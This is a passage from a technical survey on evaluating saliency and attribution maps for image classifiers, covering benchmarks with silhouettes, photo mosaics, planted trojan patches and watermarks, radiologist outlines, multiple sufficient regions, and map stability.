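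Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti reduced the birds to silhouettes and trained a ResNet-50 on the 47 species that remained distinct. They compared six methods with the measured importance of each part. One of their scores is the shared importance of the two maps, where 1 is a perfect match. Another is an area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a map ranks important pixels above randomly chosen ones, and 0.5 is chance:

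| Method | Shared importance | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

LIME came first on AUC and last on the other score. Its superpixels separated the bird from the background, which is enough for a high AUC, but they can't reliably follow the bird's parts because a silhouette has no visible edge between wing and body.

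The differences in shared importance are also small compared with the variation between images. The standard deviation for Integrated Gradients was 0.43, so many images must have scored near 0 or near 1. The standard deviation given for KernelSHAP, 1.21, is impossible for a score between 0 and 1. It is probably a copying error, because it matches KernelSHAP's standard deviation on the study's third score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

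### Mosaics of several photographs

A mosaic is a grid of several photographs. If a saliency map explains the network's output for "tabby cat", its positive scores should fall on the cats. Researchers can build mosaics from their own images and test a network without retraining it.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, used 2 × 2 mosaics with two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. They treated the map as a classifier's output. Let $tp$ be the sum of the positive scores on the target photographs and $fp$ the sum of those on the other photographs. For negative scores, using their absolute size, $fn$ is the sum on the target photographs and $tn$ the sum on the others. Three of their seven metrics are then

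$$\text{precision} = \frac{tp}{tp+fp}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{tp}{tp+fn}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{tn}{tn+fp}$$

If a map assigns totals of +6 and −1 to the pair of target photographs and +2 and −1 to the other pair, its precision is 0.75 and its specificity is 0.33. Three quarters of the positive total falls on the target photographs, but only a third of the total magnitude on the other photographs is negative and so counts as evidence against the target.

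They tested eight methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-11. One set of mosaics combined tabby cats with sports cars, and another combined two similar breeds of Swiss mountain dog. A third set had 10,000 mosaics drawn from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. As expected, precision was much higher for cats and cars than for the two dog breeds.

No method did well on every metric. On the ImageNet mosaics, LIME had the best average precision for the ResNet-50 but the fifth best for the VGG-11, for which Grad-CAM had the best. Integrated Gradients scored close to 0.5, the level of random guessing, on most metrics. Even the best average specificity for the ResNet-50 was below 0.6.

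Fresz and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha to check whether precision ranked the methods consistently from mosaic to mosaic:

| Mosaics | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Two breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The values of 0.88 and 0.71 are well above any that Tomsett and colleagues found for deletion metrics, although the two studies compared different methods. High consistency can still be misleading. Alpha for sensitivity was 0.98 on the ResNet-50's dog mosaics, even though the network could hardly tell the two breeds apart. Sensitivity is calculated only from the target photographs, so a method that rarely gives negative scores gets a high value whatever the image shows. This alpha therefore probably reflects how often each method gives negative scores rather than how well it finds the target.

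Mosaics also have two weaknesses as a source of right answers. First, they are unlike the single photographs the networks learned from. The ResNet-50's most likely label was "tabby" or "sports car" for only 44.5 per cent of the mosaics of cats and cars. Second, a photograph of one class can contain real evidence for another. When a photograph of one dog breed raises the network's score for the other breed, a faithful map highlights both dogs and its precision falls.

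### Networks that cannot use part of the image

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) removes this second weakness by changing the network. In its DiFull test, each photograph in a 2 × 2 grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the part of the network that turns features into class scores. This is equivalent to zeroing the weights that connect each head to the other photographs. A photograph therefore can't affect another photograph's class score, however similar the two are.

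A map's score is the share of its positive values that falls on the photograph connected to the class score being explained. If $P_1$ to $P_4$ are the sums of the positive values on the four photographs, the score for the first photograph is

$$\frac{P_1}{P_1+P_2+P_3+P_4}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25 on a 2 × 2 grid. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, which exposes methods that highlight anything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

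Grad-CAM makes this mistake. In one example, it highlights a butterfly in the bottom-right corner that had no connection to the score being explained. This happens because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid to get one weight per feature map, then applies that weight everywhere, even though the gradient is zero outside the connected photograph. A second butterfly outside that photograph activates the same feature maps, so it gets a positive score too.

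DiFull establishes only which pixels can't be important. It can't show whether a map marks the right pixels within the photograph that is connected to the output. Some methods pass automatically because changing a disconnected pixel never changes the output, so vanilla gradient, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion give that pixel a score of zero. A nonzero score there is definitely an error, but the test can't rank the methods that avoid it.

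Rao and colleagues also found that some differences between methods come from the layer being explained. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last layers of a network, while gradient methods explain the whole network, which is harder. When they applied the methods to the same layer, some of the differences in performance disappeared.

### Planted patterns

Another approach is to train an otherwise ordinary network to respond to a pattern. Casper, Li and colleagues did this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) using trojans, hidden rules that make a network output a chosen label whenever a trigger appears. For each patch trigger, they pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training photographs and changed the label. After this training, adding a smiley emoji to a photograph made the ResNet-50 label it "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time. The three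 other patch triggers worked 92 to 98 per cent of the time.

The network still worked as an ImageNet classifier, though its accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. Casper and colleagues also blurred the edges of the patches so that the network wouldn't simply learn to detect a sharp border.

They then tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and measured the correlation between each map and the area of the patch. Most methods barely outperformed an edge detector, if at all, even though the images contained the trigger that caused the error.

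The high success rates are good evidence that the patch caused the prediction, but not that every part of it mattered. If the network responded only to the emoji's eyes, a faithful map would highlight only the eyes and correlate poorly with the whole patch.

The choice of score also affects the results here. An earlier version of the comparison used the average absolute difference between the map and the patch area. On that score, most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except one usually lost to a blank map. The patch covers only 8 per cent of the image, so a blank map has an average error of 0.08. A map that marks the patch perfectly but gives every other pixel a value of 0.1 has a larger error, 0.09.

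A more recent experiment tests whether maps highlight a planted pattern because the network learned it or because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs and trained networks on three versions of the data:

- In the first, 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the label.
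- In the second, half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the label.
- In the third, no image had it.

Networks trained on the first version classified similar data with an AUC of 0.92, but only 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label. Networks trained on the second version had an AUC of 0.89 on both kinds of data. The first group had therefore learned to use the watermark, and the second had not.

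The saliency maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 1 for images without the watermark and about 2 for images with it, whichever data the networks had been trained on. This table shows how much of the variation in that ratio each factor explained for the first two groups of networks:

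| Method | Whether the test image had the watermark | Whether the watermark predicted the label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |

An edge detector also gave the watermark extra importance. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, the maps from Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermark less importance instead of more. Integrated Gradients did the same for the first two groups of networks, which fits its formula, since it favours pixels with high values when the baseline is zero.

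Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend far more on visual prominence than on what the network learned. Their evidence is strong for the comparison between the first two groups, but weaker for networks that had never seen a watermark. The maps for those networks gave the watermark the most importance of any group, which may be partly faithful, because an unfamiliar mark can disturb a network's output. These networks' AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had watermarks. A more direct check would compare each map with the change in the network's output when the watermark is removed from that image.

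The experiment also used only one type of convolutional network and ignored the signs of the scores. It did not include Grad-CAM, LIME or RISE.

The result implies that if the planted pattern in another benchmark stands out, a map can score well by highlighting whatever is prominent. Clark and colleagues therefore recommend patterns that blend into the image. Comparing two networks on the same image, as BAM does, also helps because the pattern is equally prominent for both.

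### Human outlines as a reference

For natural photographs and medical scans, researchers often treat the region a person has outlined as the important one. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own for comparison.

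Grad-CAM generally came closest to the reference, but its average overlap was about a quarter lower than the radiologists'. The gap was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes, which is consistent with Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Grad-CAM did better when the network was more confident. The reference was also uncertain. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding on which the radiologists agreed best, their average intersection over union with the reference was only 0.72.

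The comparison establishes that the maps are poor substitutes for a radiologist's outline. It doesn't establish that they are unfaithful, because a network can recognise a disease from something else in the picture. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube:

| The network relies on | The map highlights | Overlap with the outline | Is the map faithful? |
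|---|---|---|---|
| The collapsed lung | The collapsed lung | High | Yes |
| The collapsed lung | The tube | Low | No |
| The tube | The tube | Low | Yes |
| The tube | The collapsed lung | High | No |

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the networks or the saliency methods caused the poor results. In the third case, the map does what its users need, because it exposes a network that would fail on patients who have not yet been treated. In the fourth, a good score hides the problem. The network's accuracy doesn't show which case applies either, because a network that relies on tubes can be very accurate on data in which most patients with collapsed lungs have tubes.

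*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) rejects object outlines for the same reason. It instead places coloured shapes on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books and uses different backgrounds for training and testing. A network that relied on particular backgrounds would do badly on the test images, so high accuracy is better evidence that the network uses the shapes.

Human outlines are still common. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight networks, measures localisation with object masks, and tests faithfulness and other properties. Somani and Prasad also used object masks.

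### Whether the results carry over to ordinary networks

The main objection to planted answers is that the conditions are too artificial. The images are often simple, the patterns are prominent, and the network may have an unusual architecture. A method's score might then depend more on the benchmark than on the method.

The review by Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart supports this concern. The best method varies across the 16 benchmarks, although the networks, methods and scores they use also vary. The review suggests that the methods that never come first may be unreliable. Never coming first is weak evidence of unreliability, because the benchmarks cover 32 methods between them. If each benchmark has one winner, at least half of the methods cannot come first in any of them.

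Grad-CAM's error in DiFull doesn't carry over to every network, so whether it matters in practice depends on the architecture. An ordinary ResNet averages each of its final feature maps over the whole image and then adds up the averages with fixed weights. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell of a feature map, and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. In the original VGG, the layers after the feature maps weight each cell separately, so the gradient varies and the error can occur.

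The usual reply is that a planted test is an easy case, so if a method can't find a large patch that determines the prediction, users have little reason to trust it on a scan where the evidence is subtle. A failure is therefore more informative than a success, but only if the cause of the failure is also present in ordinary use. Integrated Gradients tends to favour pixels far from the baseline because of its formula, so this problem applies to any image. LIME has trouble with silhouettes because they lack visible edges inside them, so this problem would probably matter less on colour photographs.

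There is also some evidence that results carry over between datasets. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), the first version of the work by Rao and colleagues, found that methods performed similarly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But both tests used grids of photographs and convolutional networks, so they provide little evidence about medical scans or transformers.

Researchers can reduce the problem by testing the network they want to explain. Five of the 16 benchmarks in the review work with a user's own images, and all five use mosaics or similar grids. A researcher can also plant a pattern in a copy of the network, as Casper and colleagues did with an ImageNet classifier. The important region is then less certain than in a model built by hand, because training determines which part of the pattern the network uses. However, the copy otherwise stays close to the original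 network.

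## When one prediction has several valid maps

Sometimes several saliency maps fit a model's behaviour equally well, because separate parts of the image are each enough for the prediction. Ranking maps from best to worst overlooks this by assuming that each prediction has one best map. A map can also change after a slight alteration to the image or a rerun with a new random seed, even though the prediction stays the same. Two equally accurate networks can rely on different evidence in the same image. Researchers can measure each kind of variation, but the attribution method causes only some of it.

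### Separate regions that are each enough

Take two small networks that look at patches A and B. One outputs 1 if it sees either patch, and the other outputs 1 only if it sees both:

| | Either patch is enough | Both patches are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion scores | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| Shapley values | A: 0.5, B: 0.5 | A: 0.5, B: 0.5 |
| Minimal sufficient regions | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |

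The Shapley map is the same for both networks, and the first network's Occlusion map is blank. Only the last row directly shows that the first network has two independent reasons for its prediction.

A minimal sufficient region is a part of the image that preserves the prediction when everything else is masked, and that contains no smaller part that would also do so. In the definition that Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) use in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, a region $N$ must keep 90 per cent of the class probability $f_c(x)$:

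$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\, f_c(x), \qquad f_c(n) < 0.9\, f_c(x)\ \text{ for every smaller } n \subset N$$

They divide each image into 7 × 7 patches. These have about 563 trillion subsets, so they use a beam search, which follows only the most promising candidates:

1. Take the $w$ patches that score highest on an ordinary saliency map, and start one candidate region from each.
2. Extend every candidate in 15 ways, each time adding one high-scoring patch that it lacks.
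3. Run the network on all the extended candidates and keep the $w$ with the highest probability.
4. Repeat until the candidates reach 90 per cent of the original probability.

For a VGG network tested on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, about 80 per cent of images had a sufficient region of ten patches (a fifth of the image) or fewer. Ten patches chosen with Grad-CAM were sufficient for only about half the images.

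The number of separate regions per image is less clear. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 regions with no shared patches, but also that 79 per cent of images had one, 15 per cent had two and 3 per cent had three or four. Both can be true only if the remaining 3 per cent of images averaged more than 20 regions each, which the reported variance of 1.01 rules out. The breakdown suggests that only about 18 per cent of images had more than one region.

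In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) used a tool called MULTEX to find more than one explanation for an image's label. It first estimates how much each pixel contributes to the label by masking random areas and refining the important ones. It then places a circle at random and widens it until the pixels inside are enough to produce the label. If widening fails, it moves the circle towards pixels with higher estimates. Finally, it removes redundant pixels and selects regions that don't overlap.

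They ran both searches on a ResNet-50 with 3,923 ImageNet photographs. These shares follow from their counts:

| Search | What a region must keep | Images with more than one separate region |
|---|---|---|
| MULTEX | The top label | 92% |
| MULTEX | The top label and 90% of its probability | 48% |
| Beam search | 90% of the probability | 30% |

The result therefore depends on both the definition and the search. For a given definition, the count is a lower limit, because the search can miss regions but reports only those confirmed with the network. Redundant pixels left in a region don't inflate the count, because every sufficient region contains a minimal one.

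If regions may overlap, an image can have a very large number of minimal sufficient regions. Chockler and colleagues prove that the maximum for an image with $n$ units is $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$. An all-green image reaches this maximum if the classifier only checks whether at least half the units are green. With 49 patches, that is about 63 trillion regions, so a count is meaningless without a limit on overlap.

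Looking for several regions can expose a problem that one map would miss. In a photograph that the ResNet-50 labelled "tennis racket", two of the regions contained part of the racket and kept the label with a probability of about 0.23. A third contained part of the player's shorts and kept the label with a probability of 0.25. This is good evidence that the network associates tennis clothing with rackets. It doesn't show that the network needed the shorts when the racket was visible, because a sufficient region only shows what the network can predict from that region alone.

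Sufficient regions can also look meaningless. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) started with the full image and repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least. The pixels masked last formed the sufficient region. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 5 per cent of pixels were enough on average for 99 per cent confidence. With a faster version of the search on ImageNet, about 9 per cent were enough for 90 per cent confidence. In a photograph of a pizza, these pixels lay mostly on the plate's outline and the table. Four people who saw only 5 per cent of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images named the right class 19 per cent of the time, while the networks were right more than 92 per cent of the time.

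Carter and colleagues argue that the pixels carry real information about the class, because new networks trained only on these pixels were almost as accurate as networks trained on full images. But a trained network had chosen the pixels, so their positions could reveal the class regardless of their colours, as the masks did in the CIFAR-10 test by Rong and colleagues.

The search algorithm also affects which pixels a user sees. Carter and colleagues' two algorithms found different subsets for the same CIFAR-10 networks, and one network's subsets clustered along the bottom border only because of how the first algorithm broke ties. Each subset is sufficient for the network under the chosen masking, so a method is defective if it shows just one as if it were the only explanation.

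The number and size of regions also depend on the network's design. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran the same beam search on many networks and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing overlaps. They also removed patches from each region and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the original probability:

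| Network | Regions per image | Patches per region | Smaller sets that keep half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| ConvNeXt variant with layer normalisation | 9.3 | 6.6 | 3,090 |
| The same variant with batch normalisation | 9.3 | 6.5 | 673 |

Part of the gap between the first two rows arises because each extra patch doubles the number of possible subsets. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, since their regions are equal in number and almost equal in size. One of these networks uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of its internal signals separately, and the other uses layer normalisation, which rescales across channels. With batch normalisation, confidence falls much faster as patches are removed. The search was the same for both, so this difference comes from the networks.

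The fill used for masking could still cause errors. Shitole and colleagues found that smaller regions counted as sufficient when the masking used blur instead of black, probably because black patches create misleading edges. Testing each region again with a different fill is a simple way to check for this. If a region is sufficient with only one fill, the result may reflect the fill more than the evidence in the image.

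### Maps that move while the prediction stays the same

Researchers usually measure a map's stability by altering the image slightly and comparing the maps before and after. If the predicted class changes, the two maps explain different predictions, so a difference between them isn't a fault. The Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS; Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore discards every pair of images whose top class differs.

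FASS uses five alterations: a 15-degree rotation, a sideways shift of 20 pixels, a 50 per cent increase in brightness, random noise, and strong JPEG compression. It compares the remaining pairs of maps using structural similarity, rank correlation and the intersection over union of the 100 highest values. The correlation $\rho$ is rescaled to $(\rho + 1)/2$ so that it runs from 0 to 1, and the overall score is the average of the three measures. These are the ImageNet results, averaged over four networks, with the correlation also converted back to its usual scale:

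| Method | Structural similarity | Rescaled correlation | Usual correlation | Top-100 overlap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Integrated Gradients has a rescaled correlation of 0.60, which is weak because unrelated maps score 0.5 on this measure. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe it as moderate. The three measures are more informative separately than when averaged. For example, Grad-CAM keeps almost the same ranking of pixels while its highest values shift. Its coarse grid may absorb small changes, so its lead is not evidence that it is more faithful.

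The order of the methods was the same on CIFAR-10 and on COCO, a collection of photographs with several objects. Those results are harder to interpret because the networks were not trained on either dataset. For COCO, the researchers replaced each network's final layer with a new one and do not report training it, so its predictions were probably close to arbitrary.

The reported shares of pairs that passed the filter also conflict. One table gives an average of 63 per cent for ImageNet. Another gives the highest rate for each of the five alterations across all networks and datasets, and even those maximums average only 41 per cent. The filter is a sound idea, but it's unclear from these figures how much data it leaves.

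Rotation moved the maps more than noise did, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that tests using only noise overestimate stability. However, they describe no step that rotates the maps back before the comparison. A 15-degree turn moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 26 pixels. A faithful map should move with the object, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison penalises it for doing so. For an alteration $\tau$ that moves the image's contents, the fairer comparison is between

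$$\tau(E(x)) \quad\text{and}\quad E(\tau(x))$$

where $E$ is the attribution method. The first map is the original one, rotated, and the second is the map of the rotated image. Noise, brightness and compression don't move anything, so they need no such correction.

An average over five fixed alterations can also miss the worst case. An older measure, local Lipschitz continuity, looks for the small change $\delta$ that moves the map most for its size:

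$$L(x) = \sup_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|E(x+\delta) - E(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

This matters because changes too small to see can drastically alter a map without changing the prediction, as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019 (cited by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar). The worst case is relevant if someone may tamper with the image, and the average is more relevant to ordinary camera noise. A map that never changes is perfectly stable but can still be wrong, so neither the formula nor a high FASS score shows that a map is right.

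A saliency map can change when an image is brightened and still be faithful to the model, even if the top class stays the same. The extra brightness might wash out a bird's pale head, so that the network relies on the wing instead. To check, a researcher can cover the head and then the wing in both the original and the brightened image, and measure how much the class score drops each time. The change in the map reflects a change in the model's reliance on those parts if the drops change in the same way, but not if they stay the same.

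**Random seeds** allow a cleaner test because the image stays the same. LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE draw random masks, so two runs on the same image and network can give different maps. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar cite two studies that found this for LIME, but FASS doesn't measure it. Some of LIME's low score may therefore come from its sampling. Comparing two runs on the unaltered image would show whether it does.

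Variation between such runs is always a defect of the method, because nothing about the model has changed. Using more masks reduces it. If a superpixel's score has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs with 1,000 masks, using 4,000 masks should reduce it to about 0.05. Vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM draw no random samples, so their maps should be practically identical from run to run. The only seed that affects their maps is the one used to train the network, and changing that seed produces a different network.

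### Equally accurate networks that rely on different evidence

*Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) describes an extreme case in which every image in a dataset consists of two identical copies of a picture, side by side. One classifier looks only at the left copy and the other only at the right. Both are equally accurate, but because they use different copies, a faithful map highlights the left half for the first classifier and the right half for the second.

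Real networks show a milder version of this. Carter and colleagues found that one ResNet-18 could classify CIFAR-10 images with 94.8 per cent accuracy from a selected 5 per cent of each image's pixels. A second ResNet-18, trained in the same way from a different random start, reached only 25.8 per cent on the same pixels. A VGG-16 reached 27.5 per cent, so changing the random start made about as much difference as changing the architecture.

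This probably overstates how differently the networks treat ordinary photographs. The search picked the pixels to suit the first network on images that were 95 per cent blank, and another network may react to such strange images in its own way. Jiang and colleagues found much more common ground with coarser maps over blurred photographs. In their cross-testing, they use one network's map in an insertion test on a second network. To compare networks, they rescale the second network's insertion score $s$ using its average confidence on full images, $t$, and on fully blurred ones, $b$:

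$$\bar{s} = \frac{s-b}{t-b}$$

Scores between newer types of network were around 0.8. Maps made for older convolutional networks worked well on every type, but maps made for ConvNeXts worked much worse on the older networks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the older networks use fewer features, probably a subset of those the newer networks use.

One response is to make a map of everything that any good classifier could use. Żołna and colleagues train a separate network to produce masks $m$ that do well on average against many classifiers $f$, not just one:

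$$m = \arg\max_{m'} \mathbb{E}_f\big[S(m', f)\big]$$

Here the score $S$ is high if hiding the masked pixels leaves a classifier unsure of the class, with a penalty for masking too much. The method trains against several classifiers, saved at different stages of training. On ImageNet, boxes drawn around the resulting maps missed the object in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for a version trained against a single classifier. In the example with two copies, the ideal map would highlight both halves. Such a map is useful for finding all the signs of a disease in a scan, but it doesn't explain either classifier, and it would hide that each one ignores half the image.

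Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, take the opposite view of what a map is for. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons, and they want explanations to bring out those differences. They set three conditions for a good test of explanations:

- It should allow the best explanation to vary from one input to another.
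- It should favour different explanations for models that work differently.
- It should ignore how a model behaves on artificial inputs unlike the real data.

A fixed "correct" region, such as an outline of the object, breaks the second condition because the same map scores best for every model. Using a model's own weights as the reference only partly solves this. Suppose one linear model gives its two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The six metrics of Krishna and colleagues would score any explanation the same for both models, because the metrics use only the order and signs of the weights.

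Rawal and colleagues propose a test for explanations called AXE. For each input, it takes the few features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the real examples most similar to the input on those features alone, and uses them to predict the model's output. In their experiments on tabular data with models built to mislead LIME or SHAP, AXE always scored the correct explanation higher.

AXE would fail on the example with two copies, though. If each classifier applies the same rule to its own half, both give the same output on every real image, and each half predicts that output equally well. AXE would then give a map of the wrong half a perfect score. Any test that uses only real images has this limit. Covering the left half would distinguish the classifiers, but it creates the kind of artificial input that the third condition excludes. AXE may also be hard to apply to photographs, where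 the same pixel position can show an eye in one picture and sky in the next.

In medical imaging, Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that a claim about a network's stability must name the attribution method. They trained three networks on chest X-rays and compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning, the stage in which more of its layers could change. To keep changes in correctness out of the comparison, they used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. They applied two relatives of Grad-CAM and measured overlap as intersection over union:

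| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 has the highest overlap under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the highest under Grad-CAM++. Only the top two networks swap places, and ResNet50V2 is last under both methods, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal. The swap still shows that stability doesn't depend on the network alone.

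In their own figures, the measure seems to matter even more than the method. For both methods, ranking the networks by correlation reverses the order given by overlap and makes ResNet50V2 the most stable. One possible reason is that the masks include every pixel above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a low threshold can produce large masks, which overlap substantially even when the patterns inside them differ.

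Saliency maps that change after fine-tuning may also be faithful, because the network may now use different evidence for the same correct answer. Covering regions of the input before and after fine-tuning would show whether it does. Without that check, low overlap between the maps could mean either that the saliency method is unstable or that the network has learned something new.

Elangovan and Ting suggest that benchmarks report the variance of a network's stability score across attribution methods. With only two methods, this is the square of half the difference between the two scores. For overlap, the variance is about 0.0045 for InceptionV3, 0.0046 for ResNet50V2 and nearly zero for DenseNet201. It measures how much the score depends on the choice of method, but it would also be zero for a network with equally poor stability under every method. Because it is calculated from scores and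 not maps, it can't show a user which part of an image is uncertain.

### Reporting several maps

When several regions are each sufficient for a prediction, it is best to show each one as a separate picture with the probability that the network gives it. Shitole and colleagues use structured attention graphs to also show how that probability changes as patches are removed. A graph starts with up to three regions chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each region, it shows versions with one patch removed, then two, and so on, with the network's probability for each, until the probability falls below 40 per cent. If the probability drops sharply from one picture to the next, the removed patch matters in combination with those that remain.

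Sixty engineering students in three groups took part in a test of the graphs. For each of ten photographs, they saw two versions with different parts hidden and predicted which version would get the higher probability for the original class from the network. Before seeing any explanation, they did little better than guessing. With a graph, they averaged 8.6 correct answers, compared with 5.3 with Grad-CAM and 5.4 with I-GOS, another saliency method.

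The graphs had an advantage because they already show the network's probabilities for partly hidden images, which is what the students were questioned about. The result is still useful because the correct answers came from the network, not from what people found convincing. In a follow-up with 40 more students, those who saw only the starting regions did significantly worse than those with the full graph, so a bare list of regions may not be enough. But the full graphs took longer to read than a saliency map.

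For variation between runs, altered images or networks, a report can give each region a score and a range. This invented example concerns a photograph of a bird on a branch:

| Region | Score | Range over 20 reruns | Range over 10 slightly altered images | Range over 5 retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.50 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.54 | 0.42 to 0.57 |
| Tail | 0.20 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.00 to 0.45 |
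| Branch | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.16 |

The head matters in every column. The tail's score is reliable for this network, but some other networks ignore the tail and others depend on it heavily, so the score is weak evidence of how classifiers in general recognise this bird. The branch might count for or against the prediction. Almost all of the range in its score comes from reruns alone, so the remedy is to draw more random masks.

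Combining the columns into one range would hide these differences. If a researcher reruns the method several times on each of several networks, the variance of a region's score $\phi_i$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{Var}_r(\phi_i \mid m)\big]}_{\text{between reruns}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_m\big(\mathbb{E}_r[\phi_i \mid m]\big)}_{\text{between networks}}$$

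Here $m$ stands for the network and $r$ for the rerun. Drawing more masks shrinks the first part towards zero but does not remove the second. The second part usually reflects real differences between the networks, although a method whose maps change erratically with small changes in a network's weights could inflate it.

Averages and ranges work badly when the maps fall into distinct groups. For the two classifiers that use opposite halves of an image, the average map gives each half a score of 0.5, which describes neither classifier. A range from 0 to 1 on each half also allows for a classifier that uses both halves or neither. It is clearer to group similar maps and show one typical map from each group, with the number of networks or runs in that group.

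## When two maps contradict each other and when they answer different questions

Take a model that looks at three patches of an image. It gives 1 point if patch A or patch B is visible and another 0.3 points if C is visible, so the full image scores 1.3 and a blank one scores 0. Three common definitions of importance give three different maps:

| Definition of importance | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
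| Removal: the drop when the patch disappears from the full image | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Addition: the rise when the patch appears on a blank image | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

C is the most important patch in the first map and the least important in the other two, but the maps don't contradict each other. Every number is correct, and each map measures a different quantity. Removing A from the full image doesn't change the score because B still contributes the point, while adding A to a blank image raises the score by one point. A's Shapley value is 0.5 because A comes before B in half of the possible orders.

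### Interactions between patches

If A, B and C equal 1 when the patch is visible and 0 when it is hidden, the model's score is

$$f = A + B + 0.3\,C - AB$$

The last term is an interaction, a joint effect of several regions that is not the sum of their separate effects. It lowers the score by 1 when A and B are both visible, because the second patch adds nothing. All three maps start from A's separate effect, which is 1, and differ only in how much of the interaction they add. The addition map adds none of it, which leaves A at 1. The Shapley map adds half, which gives 0.5, and the removal map adds all of it, which gives 0.

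Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, traced the disagreement among many attribution methods to the way they handle interactions. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, prove a general formula for it. If two methods hide features in the same way, their scores for feature $i$ differ by

$$\phi_1(i) - \phi_2(i) = \sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| \ge 2} w_S\, \Delta(S)$$

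where $\Delta(S)$ is the interaction among the features in $S$, and the weight $w_S$ depends on the two methods. The sum contains only sets of two or more features, so the methods agree if there are no interactions.

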